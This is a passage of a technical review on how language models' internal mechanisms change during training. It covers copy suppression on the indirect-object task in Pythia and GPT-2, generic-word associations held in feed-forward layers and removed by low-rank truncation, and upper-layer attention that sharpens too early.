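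Copy suppression can help or hurt performance on the indirect-object task. In GPT-2 Small, it lowers the score of the correct name, because the model already favors that name before the suppressing head acts, but the effect is too weak to change the answer. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that it helps in Pythia. There, the model already predicts both names strongly before the suppressing heads act, and the heads lower the score of the name that occurs more often, which is the incorrect one.

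Prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned provide similar evidence. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?* (Campregher et al.) reports that the heads that favor the factual answer do so by suppressing copying in general, and that strengthening them can also suppress correct facts. So a suppressing head need not represent who gave the drink to whom. It may follow a simple rule, such as making the most frequent name less likely, which would mislead the model wherever the repeated name is the right one.

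### Whether training removed the copying

Ablating the suppressing head mostly doesn't bring the error back, which suggests that late training did more than add one opposing head while leaving the copying unchanged. Without head 9, the finished 160M model's LD falls from +3.790 to +1.131, but its accuracy is still 78 percent. The 410M and 1B models keep accuracies of 90 and 99 percent without their strongest suppressing heads.

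This result does not rule out suppression, because multiple heads contribute to it. In a separate search, Dahiya and Blondin found 14 heads that lower the repeated name's score in the finished 160M model, and other heads raise the correct name's score. A test of suppression would have to disable the components that favor the correct name over the repeated one together.

The copying heads themselves changed. When Dahiya and Blondin repeated the control-mean replacement after the dip and at the end of training, it helped much less, and no longer consistently. In another test on the released 160M model, they replaced the outputs of the same 21 heads with outputs from prompts with a different first mention. This helped the model early in training but hurt it by the end, which means the heads had become useful.

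Tigges and colleagues had already followed one of those 21, head 6 in layer 4. It began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens, close to the floor, and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion (roughly step 14,000). Other heads took over such roles, and the model's performance stayed stable. Descriptions of what a head does are only approximate, however. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a different head in this model, which Tigges and colleagues had described as attending to the previous token. On 150 examples from the Pile, that head attended most to the previous token only 42 percent of the time.

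A smaller ablation effect can also be misleading, because a head that suppresses copying in response to it stops doing so once the copying heads are ablated. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 Small, later heads made up for part of the loss, and two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39 percent of that compensation. The same process in Pythia could hide copying that is still active. But it would not easily explain why the 21 heads became useful, since the suppression would have to exceed the copying that triggered it.

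Erasing the first mention of the repeated name raised LD by 2.152 at the floor and by 2.079 at the end, which supports the view that copying continued. Without the effect of the first "John", the finished 160M model would favor "Mary" even more strongly, with an LD of about 5.87. This fits the finding by Tigges and colleagues that both names are strongly predicted before suppression. But erasing a position removes everything the model has stored there, so the result can't show that the same heads are responsible at both stages.

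The evidence points to a mixture of suppression and removal. The finished model still promotes the repeated name but suppresses it more strongly. The heads that caused the early error, however, no longer do the same harm, which is closer to removal. To find out how much of their copying is left, one could measure each early copying head's direct contribution to the repeated name's logit at the end of training, with the suppressing heads' outputs held fixed.

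### Other models and the Greater-Than task

Dahiya and Blondin tested several other models, though less thoroughly. They replaced the second name in the prompt, the model's state at that position, or the output of its first feed-forward layer. Each replacement came from a sentence without the repetition.

| Model | What they replaced | Early change in LD | Change in LD at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
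| Pythia 2.8B | Second name in the prompt | +0.456 | −4.076 |
| Pythia 6.9B | State at the second mention | +0.837 | −4.118 |
| Pythia 12B | State at the second mention | +0.434 | −3.955 |
| GPT-2 Small, run A | First feed-forward output | +1.123 | −4.081 |
| GPT-2 Small, run B | First feed-forward output | +1.472 | −4.607 |
| OLMo 1B | State at the second mention | +0.045 | −5.137 |

The early-change column is again the more informative one, and the change in OLMo is small. OLMo's early accuracy was 43.7 percent with an LD of −0.220, so the replacement corrected only about a fifth of the deficit. The dip was also shallower in the largest Pythia model, at 42 percent accuracy.

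Dahiya and Blondin also traced the head that later suppresses the repeated name in the two GPT-2 runs. Replacing its output changed LD by about 0.002 at step 1,500, but lowered it by 1.9 in one run and 1.5 in the other at the end of training. The suppressing head was different in each run, so the order in which copying and suppression developed was more consistent than the location of the head.

A related reversal occurred with numbers. In the Greater-Than task, the model continues "The war lasted from the year 1723 to the year 17", and any two-digit number above 23 is acceptable. The score is

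Σ p(numbers above 23) − Σ p(numbers up to 23)

Dahiya and Blondin replaced the state at "23" with the state from a prompt with a different starting year.

| Pythia model | Accuracy at step 1,000 | Change in score at step 1,000 | Change in score at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 32.0% | +0.082 | −0.737 |
| 410M | 55.3% | +0.097 | −0.667 |
| 1B | 26.7% | +0.319 | −0.733 |

Information about the starting year was harmful early in training and necessary later. This happened in the 410M model even though accuracy was not below chance at the tested checkpoint, so a behavioral score would not have revealed it. Dahiya and Blondin did not look for copying heads in this task, and a common cause is only a possibility.

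On a task with two competing facts, such as the capitals of two countries, accuracy fell from 56.7 percent to 8.3 percent during training and then rose to 91.7 percent. An attention head that makes the wrong answer less likely in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip. Subject-verb agreement showed no such pattern. Replacing the state at a misleading noun between subject and verb improved the score by about 0.02 both early and late in training.

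### Why copying comes first

Dahiya and Blondin do not establish why models learn to copy a repeated name before they learn to suppress it. They suggest that suppression may become useful only once copying has made the name a likely prediction, or that the order may come from the training data. McDougall and colleagues had earlier listed three untested ideas, including that suppressing heads form to counteract naive copying learned early in training, and had suggested checking this one on saved checkpoints. Pythia models learn to copy first, as we would expect if this idea were right.

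The loss function gives a reason to expect suppression to develop after copying. The gradient that lowers a wrong token's logit grows with the token's probability. Before a model copies names, it gives any particular name a very small probability, so the gradient is small too. Copying raises both. This makes the order plausible, but testing it would require preventing or delaying copying during training and observing whether suppression still develops.

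Some smaller experiments do show that the data matter. Dahiya and Blondin trained eight-layer models on Wikipedia text, replacing some of the sequences with examples of the naming task. They then tested the models on names that did not appear in those examples.

| Share of task examples | Lowest accuracy after the start | Final accuracy, new names | Final accuracy, familiar names |
|---|---|---|---|
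| 5% | 45.7% | 90.3% | 100% |
| 15% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 100% |
| 30% | No dip below the starting value | 75.7% | 100% |

Without any task examples, the model ended at 28.3 percent on new names. With task examples at 5 and 15 percent, performance dipped and then recovered in all three runs. With the most frequent practice, the model avoided the dip but generalized less well to new names.

An even simpler task had the same conflict between a common rule and a rare exception. The model read three symbols and usually had to repeat the last one, but when the first and third symbols matched, it had to output the middle one. Between 90 and 98 percent of the examples followed the common rule. Accuracy on the exceptions fell below chance in all ten runs before rising, and in nine of them, replacing the repeated symbol first helped and later hurt. A mostly reliable copying rule can therefore be enough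 to produce the dip, though the study did not examine whether these models used the same mechanism as Pythia.

Later training does not always remove the preference for the repeated name. Dahiya and Blondin also trained two eight-layer models on ordinary web text alone, for 200,000 and 105,000 steps. Both came to favor the repeated name slightly, with LD reaching about −0.26. Replacing the state at the second mention improved LD at 64 of the 65 checkpoints in the longer run and at all 46 in the shorter one. The longer run ended at an LD of +0.141, but the shorter one ended at −0.231, still favoring the repeated name.

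The detailed account of copying followed by suppression covers only the 160M, 410M and 1B Pythia models, on short and mostly formulaic sentences. Head 9 went from almost inactive to strongly active between two neighboring public checkpoints, but Dahiya and Blondin's own 160M training run has more closely spaced checkpoints. In a joint test of both groups of heads from that run, the copying group was reliably harmful from step 1,800, the earliest checkpoint tested, and the suppressing group became reliably helpful only at step 6,000.

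## Generic next words stored in feed-forward layers

In the naming task, a generic word such as "the" can also follow "gave a drink to", and models learn to predict it long before they can pick out the right name. Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) argue in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* that feed-forward layers tend to store such associations, while attention layers learn to use the rest of the context. In their artificial task, the association stays in the weights through the end of training, and removing a single layer makes the model give the answer that depends on context instead.

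### The noisy recall task

The vocabulary has N ordinary tokens (65 characters from Shakespeare) and one generic token. One ordinary token serves as the trigger in every sequence. A program generates each sequence in three steps:

1. It picks a "right" token at random from the ordinary ones. This token stays the same within the sequence but changes from one sequence to the next.
2. It writes 256 tokens. After the trigger comes the right token with probability 1 − α or the generic token with probability α. After any other token, the next one follows the character-pair frequencies in Shakespeare.
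3. It ends the sequence with the trigger. The model must predict the next token, which follows the same rule as after earlier triggers.

If Q is the trigger, # the generic token and m the right token, a sequence might contain

… e Q m a … o Q # h … r Q m y … Q

With α = 0.5, the best prediction gives m and # a probability of 0.5 each. The trigger alone is enough to predict #. To predict m, the model has to find earlier triggers and copy what followed them, ignoring the places where # followed. A bigram model can't do this, because across sequences every ordinary token is equally likely to be the right one. It would give # a probability of 0.5 and each ordinary token about 0.008, a ratio of 65 to 1.

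Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with α = 0.5 and tested it with α = 0, so that only the right token counted as correct. Within about five steps, the model predicted # with probability close to 1. It then slowly learned to find the right token, and the probability of # settled near 0.5. By the end, the second attention layer attended to earlier occurrences of the right token and skipped each # that followed a trigger.

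Removing the second feed-forward layer from the finished model raised the probability of the right token to about 0.98. The attention path had learned to predict the right token almost perfectly, and the feed-forward layer was adding the generic next word. In other designs, the generic association was not always stored in the same place.

| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second |
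|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Nonlinear | Model mostly predicts # | Right token rises to about 0.98 |
| Nonlinear | Linear | Right token rises, with the lower test loss | Right token rises |
| Linear | Nonlinear | Model predicts # more | Right token rises |

Removing the layer would raise the training loss to at least 1.97, because # would then have a probability of at most 0.02. The lowest possible training loss is log 2, or 0.69. The association persists because it lowers the training loss. It also hurts performance on the test, so it meets both parts of the definition of a spurious dependency.

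### Why the feed-forward path learns the generic token first

To explain the order, Chen and colleagues analyzed a simpler model with one attention layer and one linear feed-forward matrix, whose outputs are summed. The vector at each position encodes the current and previous tokens in separate dimensions. All ordinary tokens are equally common, and all trainable weights start at zero.

The feed-forward weights first learn the bigram term that Im and colleagues derived, here for a single current token. Every training example ends in the trigger, so every example contributes to the gradient on the same weights. On average, one step with learning rate η changes them by

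trigger → generic token: η · (α − 1/(N + 1))

trigger → each ordinary token: η · ((1 − α)/N − 1/(N + 1))

With N = 65 and α = 0.5, the first weight rises by 0.48η and each of the others falls by 0.0075η.

The attention path gets a smaller gradient. Attention is still uniform, so the gradient on the value weight from a context token to # is multiplied by that token's share of the context, about 1/N. The average change is roughly ηα/N, or 0.0077η. After one step, the feed-forward path favors # about N times as strongly as the attention path.

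Chen and colleagues identify gradient noise as the key factor. They prove that the number of training examples m only has to grow with the logarithm of N for the feed-forward path to predict # reliably after one step. Their guarantee for the attention path requires m proportional to N and a learning rate about N times larger. This is a sufficient condition, so attention may need fewer examples.

Their variance formulas also give the noise in a single weight's gradient relative to its average size, where T is the context length:

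feed-forward weight: √((1 − α)/α) / √m

value weight: √(N/(αT) + (1 − α)/α) / √m

For the sizes in the experiment, these ratios are 1.0/√m and 1.2/√m. Noise was about equally strong in both paths, so the smaller average gradient probably explains more of the delay than the noise does. The noise matters more when the vocabulary is much larger than the context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the same context length, the second ratio is about 20/√m, so a value weight would need nearly 400 times as many examples to be as reliable as a feed-forward weight.

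### Why attention comes to avoid the generic token

The feed-forward weight for # changes in proportion to α − p, where p is the model's current probability for #, so it stops growing once p reaches α. The remaining error is in predicting which ordinary token is right.

The value matrix can reduce this error because the right token appears more often than other ordinary tokens in its own sequence. It learns to raise the logit of whichever ordinary token it receives. Attending to the right token then improves the prediction, so the query-key weights also get a useful gradient. This gradient favors attention to positions just after a trigger, and among those, to ordinary tokens over #. Attending to # would add little, since the feed-forward path already predicts # as often as it should.

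Chen and colleagues proved this order of preference for one step on the query-key weights. The proof assumes unlimited data, a feed-forward path that keeps the probability of # at exactly α, and an α of at most about 0.38, which is below the experiment's value. Their separate calculation for the earliest steps assumes that # is rarer than the ordinary tokens, and they note that the result would reverse if # were more common. "The" is among the most common words in English, so that calculation doesn't explain how attention treats it in a real model.

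The same behavior appeared when the generic token was added to the data later in training. Chen and colleagues first trained a model with α = 0, and it attended to every token that followed a trigger. When they continued its training with α = 0.5, the model predicted # almost exclusively for a few steps, and its attention then learned to skip #.

### Low-rank truncation

The idea of deleting part of a feed-forward layer to improve a model's answers came from earlier work on trained models. Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023), in *The Truth is in There*, introduced a method called LASER, short for layer-selective rank reduction. It starts from the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

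W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one direction in the input (v) and writes one direction to the output (u). Each part's singular value σ measures its strength, and the parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. LASER keeps the first few parts and deletes the rest, without further training. A search on validation questions determines which matrix to truncate and how many parts to keep.

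On a set of factual questions, the best single truncation raised the accuracy of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, from 13.1 to 24.0 percent. The gains came mostly from truncating late feed-forward layers, while truncating early ones did harm. Many of the questions that GPT-J got right only after truncation were about facts that are rare in its training text. Before truncation, it had often answered them with words like "the" or "of". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak parts, the model produced either common words or wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language. They suggested that conflicting answers combine into a generic word, but did not explain why training stores those answers in the weak parts.

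Chen and colleagues proved that this can happen in a very small case, where a single matrix learns to map each of two tokens to itself with probability 1 − α and to a generic token with probability α. For α between 0.2 and 0.4, the trained matrix has two parts, and the weaker one holds the generic association. Without the weaker part, the probability of the right token approaches 1 as training continues. In the noisy recall task, a transformer with no feed-forward layers also improved slightly when the researchers truncated one of its attention matrices to 5 percent of its rank, but truncating it to 1 percent ruined the predictions.

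*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that removing the weakest fifth of the directions in several models' output matrices raised the loss by 0.11 to 1.24 more than removing a random fifth.

### "The" and "Spain" in Pythia

Chen and colleagues tested the naming task and factual sentences such as "Madrid is located in" throughout Pythia's training. In both, the 1-billion-parameter model gave "the" a high probability from about step 10. On the naming task, it kept predicting "the" until about step 1,000. The probability of the correct name began to rise after step 500 and exceeded that of both "the" and the repeated name after step 2,000.

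They also tested 30 prepositions, alone and at the end of sentences, and found that "the" became a top prediction at around step 10 in three Pythia models. This doesn't show that the models had linked "the" to prepositions, because a model that early in training may predict a word as common as "the" after almost anything. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found that Pythia's output matrix learns to encode overall word frequencies along a single direction within a few hundred steps. A test of the preposition link would compare these prompts with ones where "the" is a poor continuation.

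The table shows how truncation changed the probabilities after "Madrid is located in".

| Next word | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

These figures seem to come from step 14,000, about a tenth of the way through training, since their ratios nearly match those Chen and colleagues report for that checkpoint.

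Besides raising the probability of generic words, the deleted parts must have lowered the probability of "Spain" relative to the other place words. If one only banned "the" and "a" and rescaled the other probabilities, "southern" and "northern" would each come to about 0.05, close to their values after truncation. "Spain" would come to only 0.18, which is below its value after truncation.

The truncation kept only 1.25 percent of the rank of one matrix in the last feed-forward layer. Chen and colleagues searched for the best layer and rank for each set of prompts, so truncating an arbitrary late layer might not help. At the final checkpoints of models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, truncation still made "the" much less probable relative to the correct answer on 20 factual prompts.

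Other evidence places word-pair statistics in feed-forward layers too, but in a different part of the network. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched for small sets of weights that reproduce bigram predictions when all other weights in the layers are set to zero. In the final 1-billion-parameter Pythia, 82.1 percent of these weights were in feed-forward layers, with the largest concentration in the first. Such sets matched bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model was closest to a bigram model. By the end of training, matching them equally well required more weights.

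Ablating such a set left the model repeating one common word, while ablating a random set of the same size had almost no effect. The late-layer truncation that favors "Spain" therefore can't be removing all word-pair knowledge. It may remove only the late layers' preference for generic words, and the first layer may still supply the association between "in" and "the".

### Whether predicting "the" is an error

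"The" may be a correct prediction of real text. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that the ten most common tokens make up 23 to 25 percent of English Wikipedia. The full Pythia model continued the prompt with "Madrid is located in the north of Spain". The geography is wrong, but "the" is grammatical and the sentence still names the country. If half of the similar sentences in the training text continue with "the", a probability of 0.5 minimizes the loss, and more training on the same text would not lower that probability. One would have to count those continuations to find out whether 0.499 is too high.

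Truncation made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, which supports this objection. It raised perplexity on the model's training text from 4.8 to between 4.9 and 5.0, or by 0.02 to 0.04 in loss per token. Because the deleted parts had been lowering the loss, gradient descent would tend to keep them.

The association is therefore spurious for a test that accepts only "Spain", but not for next-word prediction, where "the" may be the best single guess. If an association survives training, that does not by itself show that training failed to correct something.

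Some of the gains from truncation may also reflect the form of the answer more than its content. Chen and colleagues point out that the untruncated model predicts "Spain" when prompted with "Madrid is located in the country of". On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, truncation helped with one worked example in the prompt but not with eight. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | One example | One example, truncated | Eight examples | Eight examples, truncated |
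|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0 | 66.1 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 | 53.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6 | 73.6 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

More examples show the model more clearly what an answer should look like, so truncation may have little to add. Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Compress to Impress*, using a faster version of LASER. They needed only 100 examples to choose which matrices to truncate, which they explain by arguing that adapting a model to a task depends mainly on the style of the prompts.

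A common word can still lead a model to a wrong answer. Liu, Arora and colleagues describe the influence of word frequency by

p(word | context) ∝ p(word)^λ · L(word)

where p(word) is the word's overall frequency and L(word) is the support it gets from the context. At λ = 1, frequency has its full effect, and at λ = 0 it has none. In one GSM8K problem, a child invites four friends and shares cookies with them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote "There are 4 friends" and then a comma, and went on to divide the cookies among the friends alone. The word "invited" had a probability of 16 percent at that point. When Liu and colleagues reduced λ by 35 percent, "invited" came first and the model remembered to count the host.

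This model originally solved 87.7 percent of 1,536 problems correctly, and the same change cut its errors by 14.3 percent. Random changes of the same size made it worse. All nine models that Liu and colleagues tested improved at their best setting, but the gain was statistically significant in only two. They still consider the frequency direction useful because it gives the model a sensible guess when the context provides little information. Models rely on it less as informative context accumulates. Larger models and those with extra training in reasoning or mathematics also generally rely on it less.

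## Upper attention layers that sharpen too early

In the noisy recall task, attention became selective late and focused on the right token, but attention can also become selective too soon. Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the upper layers of GPT-style models learn sharp attention patterns before the lower layers have learned stable features for them to match. They call this premature upper-layer attention specialization. Briefly slowing learning in the upper layers at the start of training changed the finished model.

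The problem arises because a head in an upper layer computes its queries and keys from the residual stream, and the lower layers wrote much of what the stream contains at that point. The lower layers might at first record only which word is at each position, and later also record which noun is the subject. An upper head that has already learned to match particular words would have to unlearn that match before it could attend to the subject. Zucchet and colleagues showed that attention is often slow to find the right token, and having to unlearn a wrong one first would add to the delay.

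### Why an early match is hard to undo

An attention head gives each available position k a score sₖ, then turns the scores into weights aₖ in the same way that a model turns logits into probabilities. The derivative of one weight with respect to one score is

∂aⱼ/∂sₖ = aⱼ(δⱼₖ − aₖ)

where δⱼₖ is 1 if j and k are the same position and 0 otherwise. Let gⱼ be the rate at which the loss rises with the weight on position j. By the chain rule, the gradient on a score is

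∂L/∂sₖ = aₖ · (gₖ − Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ)

Because of the factor aₖ, a position with almost no weight gets almost no gradient, however useful it would be. For example, suppose only one of 100 positions helps, so g is −1 there and 0 everywhere else. The table shows the gradient on the helpful position's score as one wrong position takes more of the weight and the other 99 share the rest equally.

| Attention | Weight on the right position | Gradient on its score |
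|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.01 | −0.0099 |
| 90% on a wrong position | 0.001 | −0.001 |
| 99% on a wrong position | 0.0001 | −0.0001 |
| 99.9% on a wrong position | 0.00001 | −0.00001 |

When the wrong position receives 99 percent of the attention, the gradient is about 98 times smaller than under uniform attention. That position's score is 9.2 higher than each of the others, and training has to reverse that lead with these small gradients.

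The argument is weaker if the wrong position raises the loss. If g is 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, the gradient on its score is a(1 − a), where a is its attention weight. At a weight of 99 percent the gradient is 0.0099, the same as under uniform attention, and it falls to about 0.001 only at 99.9 percent. So a head can still learn to stop attending to a harmful position, but it has trouble finding a better one when the current position is merely useless.

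The size of each update also depends on the optimizer. Zhu and colleagues trained with a variant of Adam, so small gradients don't necessarily produce small updates. But a head uses the same query and key matrices in every context, so weak gradients from a few contexts can still be outweighed by stronger ones from the rest. The softmax formula is therefore a reason to expect a delay, but it doesn't determine how long the delay lasts.

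### Slowing the upper queries and keys

To test whether early sharpening does harm, Zhu and colleagues trained a 270-million-parameter model on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. They then repeated the run, changing only the learning rate for the query and key matrices in the upper half of the layers. Early in training, they set this rate to a quarter of its usual value.

The slow period ended when the lower layers showed signs of copying tokens from earlier in the text, defined as a copying score of at least 0.005 at three evaluations in a row. It could end no earlier than 3 percent and no later than 12 percent of the way through training. After it ended, the learning rate returned to normal over the next 1 percent of training. In practice, the slow period ended at about 4 percent, after roughly 190 steps or 100 million tokens.

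A model at that point is probably still in or near the n-gram stage. Pythia was at that stage after a similar number of steps, though each of its steps contains four times as many tokens. If the timing is similar, the upper layers initially had little to match except word identity and frequency.

The change lowered the final perplexity from 26.80 to 26.30, a drop of about 0.019 in loss. The modified model also needed 13 percent fewer tokens to reach the unmodified model's final loss.

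Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison in a model with 700 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens, using three pairs of runs. Perplexity fell from 18.23 to 18.10, and the saving in tokens was 7.7 percent. Loss improved by 0.0071 with a standard deviation of 0.0004, which is unlikely to be due to chance but is less than half the improvement in the smaller model.

Both models processed only about ten tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 2,000 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. An unmodified model trained for that long might correct its early matches, so the result shows only that the effect lasts through a short run.

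### Comparisons with other changes to training

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the learning rate was simply too high by halving it for all weights throughout training. This raised perplexity from 26.85 to 31.42, whereas slowing only the upper queries and keys lowered it to 26.41. Slowing all the weights held back the features that the upper layers depend on. A fifth of the way through training, the half-rate model's lower layers had a copying score of 0.0103, against 0.0164 with the selective change, yet its upper attention was sharper.

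Halving the learning rate worsened the results considerably, which suggests that the original rate was already low. Jinbo Wang, Mingze Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, searched for the best peak learning rate for several models. They chose 0.0006 for a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters and 0.00075 to 0.0008 for a LLaMA model with 237 million. Zhu and colleagues used 0.00025. The best rate depends on the data and the length of training, so these values don't transfer directly. Still, the selective change might help less in a model with a better-tuned rate.

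Another comparison tested whether soft attention is enough. The entropy of a head's attention weights, −Σ aₖ log aₖ, measures how widely the head spreads its attention, and is highest when all positions get equal weight. Zhu and colleagues appear to report entropy on a scale where uniform attention has a value of 1. Early in training, they added a penalty to the loss whenever the average entropy of the upper layers fell below 0.80, and they left the learning rates unchanged. The table compares this penalty with different reductions of the upper query and key learning rate.

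| Early change | Upper attention entropy at 3% of training | Reduction in final perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62–0.63 | – |
| Entropy penalty | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Half the learning rate | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| A quarter of the learning rate | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| An eighth of the learning rate | 0.98 | 0.49 |

The entropy penalty and the half learning rate produced similar entropies, but the half learning rate improved perplexity about six times as much. Sharpness itself therefore seems to cause little of the damage.

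This also counts against the softmax argument as the main explanation. On this scale, an entropy of 0.62 over 1,000 positions equals attention spread evenly over about 70 positions, far from 99 percent on one. Some heads were surely much sharper than the average, but if vanishing gradients in those heads caused most of the harm, a penalty that kept attention soft should have prevented more of it.

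A better explanation may be that the penalty limits the size of the scores without stopping the upper layers from learning the wrong matches. Once the penalty ends, the scores can grow along the directions the head has already learned. A lower learning rate, by contrast, slows the learning itself. At 3 percent of training, the product of the query and key matrices had moved 3.27 from its starting point in the unmodified model and 0.71 with a quarter of the learning rate. Measuring the same movement under the entropy penalty would test this explanation.

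Sharp attention can also be useful. In *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026) trained one-layer models on sequences in which some tokens, such as "cat", indicate the next token and others, such as "sat", do not. Raising the learning rate of the queries and keys made attention concentrate on the informative tokens, with little change in predictive performance. Zhu and colleagues did the opposite, but the results are compatible because the one-layer model matches fixed token vectors and has no lower layers whose features could change after attention has sharpened.

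Forcing attention to be sharp does not reliably help either. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) tests models trained on abstract, rule-generated data before other tasks. It reports that a small group of sharply focused heads held the useful effects of this early training, but a penalty that pushed heads toward similar sharpness did not produce the same benefit. This result and the entropy penalty result both suggest that what a head matches is more important than how sharply it focuses.

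The evidence that the slow period should last until copying appears in the lower layers is weaker. Ending it at a fixed 3 or 6 percent of training lowered perplexity by 0.51 and 0.47, respectively, compared with 0.59 for the copying rule. The unmodified models in these comparisons had perplexities from 26.71 to 26.85, so a difference of about 0.1 could be chance. A short delay helps, but the signal used to end it may not matter much.

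### What the finished models depend on

The early change also affected how much the finished model relied on attention in its upper layers. Zhu and colleagues set all upper-layer queries and keys to zero at the end of training. This made every attention score zero, so each head gave equal weight to all available positions.

| Model | Increase in perplexity | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 146.1 | about 1.86 |
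| Slow start for upper queries and keys | 17.4 | about 0.51 |

Because perplexity grows exponentially with loss, the first column makes the contrast look larger than it is. Measured in loss, the unmodified model depended between three and four times as much on selective attention in its upper layers as the modified one. This is still a big difference for a change that lasted about a twentieth of the run, including the return to the normal rate.

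This dependence is not necessarily an error, since a good model also has to attend to some positions more than others. The modified model predicted text slightly better while depending less on its upper attention, which suggests that its other components contributed more to its predictions. But the test does not show that the unmodified model's extra dependence came from wrong matches.

Attention sinks are another possible explanation. A sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that gets a large share of a head's attention regardless of its meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found sinks in GPT-2, Pythia, OPT and LLaMA models. In the largest GPT-2 model, 77 percent of heads gave the first token an average weight above 0.3.

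Sinks can be useful because they let a head do almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token's value vector is small, so the head adds little to the residual stream when it attends there. Without the starting token, attention in this model became much more even, and changing one word affected the representations of other words more.

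Setting queries and keys to zero would make every resting head add the average of the whole context instead. The unmodified model may therefore have lost more because it had more or stronger sinks, rather than because its heads had matched the wrong tokens. Gu and colleagues also found that lower learning rates delay and weaken sinks, so the early change could have done the same.

Sinks are less likely to explain the low entropy early in training. In the small LLaMA-style models that Gu and colleagues trained, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000, whereas Zhu and colleagues measured low entropy after only about 140 steps. To separate the two explanations in the finished model, one could leave each head's weight on the first token unchanged and spread the remaining weight evenly.

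These measurements show that early attention affects the final model, but they do not identify a particular pair of tokens that the upper layers wrongly matched, or show that a specific spurious dependency survived. A direct test would be to find a head that, at 3 percent of training, attends to a misleading word, such as the noun nearest the verb in a subject-verb agreement sentence, and follow that head to the end of training in both models. Ablating it could then show whether the slow start prevented the wrong match or only weakened it.

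### Why gated feed-forward layers almost remove the effect

The slow start lowered perplexity by only 0.018 in a LLaMA-style model. Unlike GPT-style models, LLaMA-style models rescale the residual stream with a simpler method called RMSNorm, leave out the constant terms known as biases, and use gated feed-forward layers. When Zhu and colleagues tested these components separately, RMSNorm and removing biases helped only modestly, while gating accounted for most of the difference.

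An ordinary feed-forward layer transforms its input x by

output = W₂ · φ(W₁x)

where φ is a nonlinear function such as GELU. A gated layer computes two signals and multiplies them entry by entry (⊙) before the output matrix:

output = W₂ · [ψ(W₁x) ⊙ W₃x]

The common versions, SwiGLU and GEGLU, use different functions for ψ. The table shows measurements from the upper half of the model, 3 percent of the way through training. Output size is the root mean square of the values that feed-forward layers add to the stream.

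| Feed-forward layer | Hidden units | Output size | Size of attention scores | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 3,840 | 0.121 | 1.31 | 0.63 |
| GELU | 2,560 | 0.094 | 1.15 | 0.68 |
| GEGLU | 2,560 | 0.057 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| SwiGLU | 2,560 | 0.054 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

Gated (SwiGLU) layers added less to the residual stream than ordinary layers with the same number of hidden units, and the attention scores were also smaller. But attention was still sharper with SwiGLU than with the entropy penalty, which gave an entropy of 0.80 and barely improved the model. This is further evidence that average sharpness is a poor measure of the problem.

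The smaller outputs follow from multiplying two signals that are both small when training begins. Zhu and colleagues calculated how much energy, or squared size, a gated layer adds compared with an ordinary one. For GEGLU, the ratio is

(2,560 / 3,840) × 0.384 ≈ 0.256

The first factor is the ratio of hidden units, and 0.384 is the mean square of the second signal with the initial weights used. For SwiGLU, the predicted ratio is 0.216. At 3 percent of training, squaring the measured output sizes gives ratios of about 0.23 and 0.20, close to the predictions.

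The reduction therefore depends on the starting weights as well as on gating. If the second signal had a mean square of 1.5, the formula would give no reduction for GEGLU. An ordinary layer with smaller initial output weights might provide some of the same protection and would be a useful comparison.

To connect these outputs with attention, Zhu and colleagues derived a limit on how fast scores based on unsettled features can grow in one training step:

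growth ≤ C · η · R²

Here η is the learning rate of the upper queries and keys, R is the energy of the unsettled features entering the head, and C depends on the current weights and gradients. These features enter the calculation four times, twice in the score (through the query and the key) and twice in the gradient that changes the weights, so the limit grows with the fourth power of their size. Energy is the square of size, so this appears as R².

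Cutting the learning rate to a quarter also cuts the limit to a quarter. A gated layer lowers the limit by lowering R. For example, if feed-forward outputs make up half of the unsettled energy, replacing an ordinary layer with SwiGLU lowers R to about 61 percent of its previous value, since (1 + 0.216)/2 is 0.608. This lowers the limit to 37 percent of its previous value.

The formula requires that scores based on unsettled features do not come mainly from settled features, and measurements at 3 percent of training supported this. It gives only an upper limit on growth in a single step, so real scores may grow much more slowly. It also does not predict whether a wrong match will survive later training.

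### Related results and other methods

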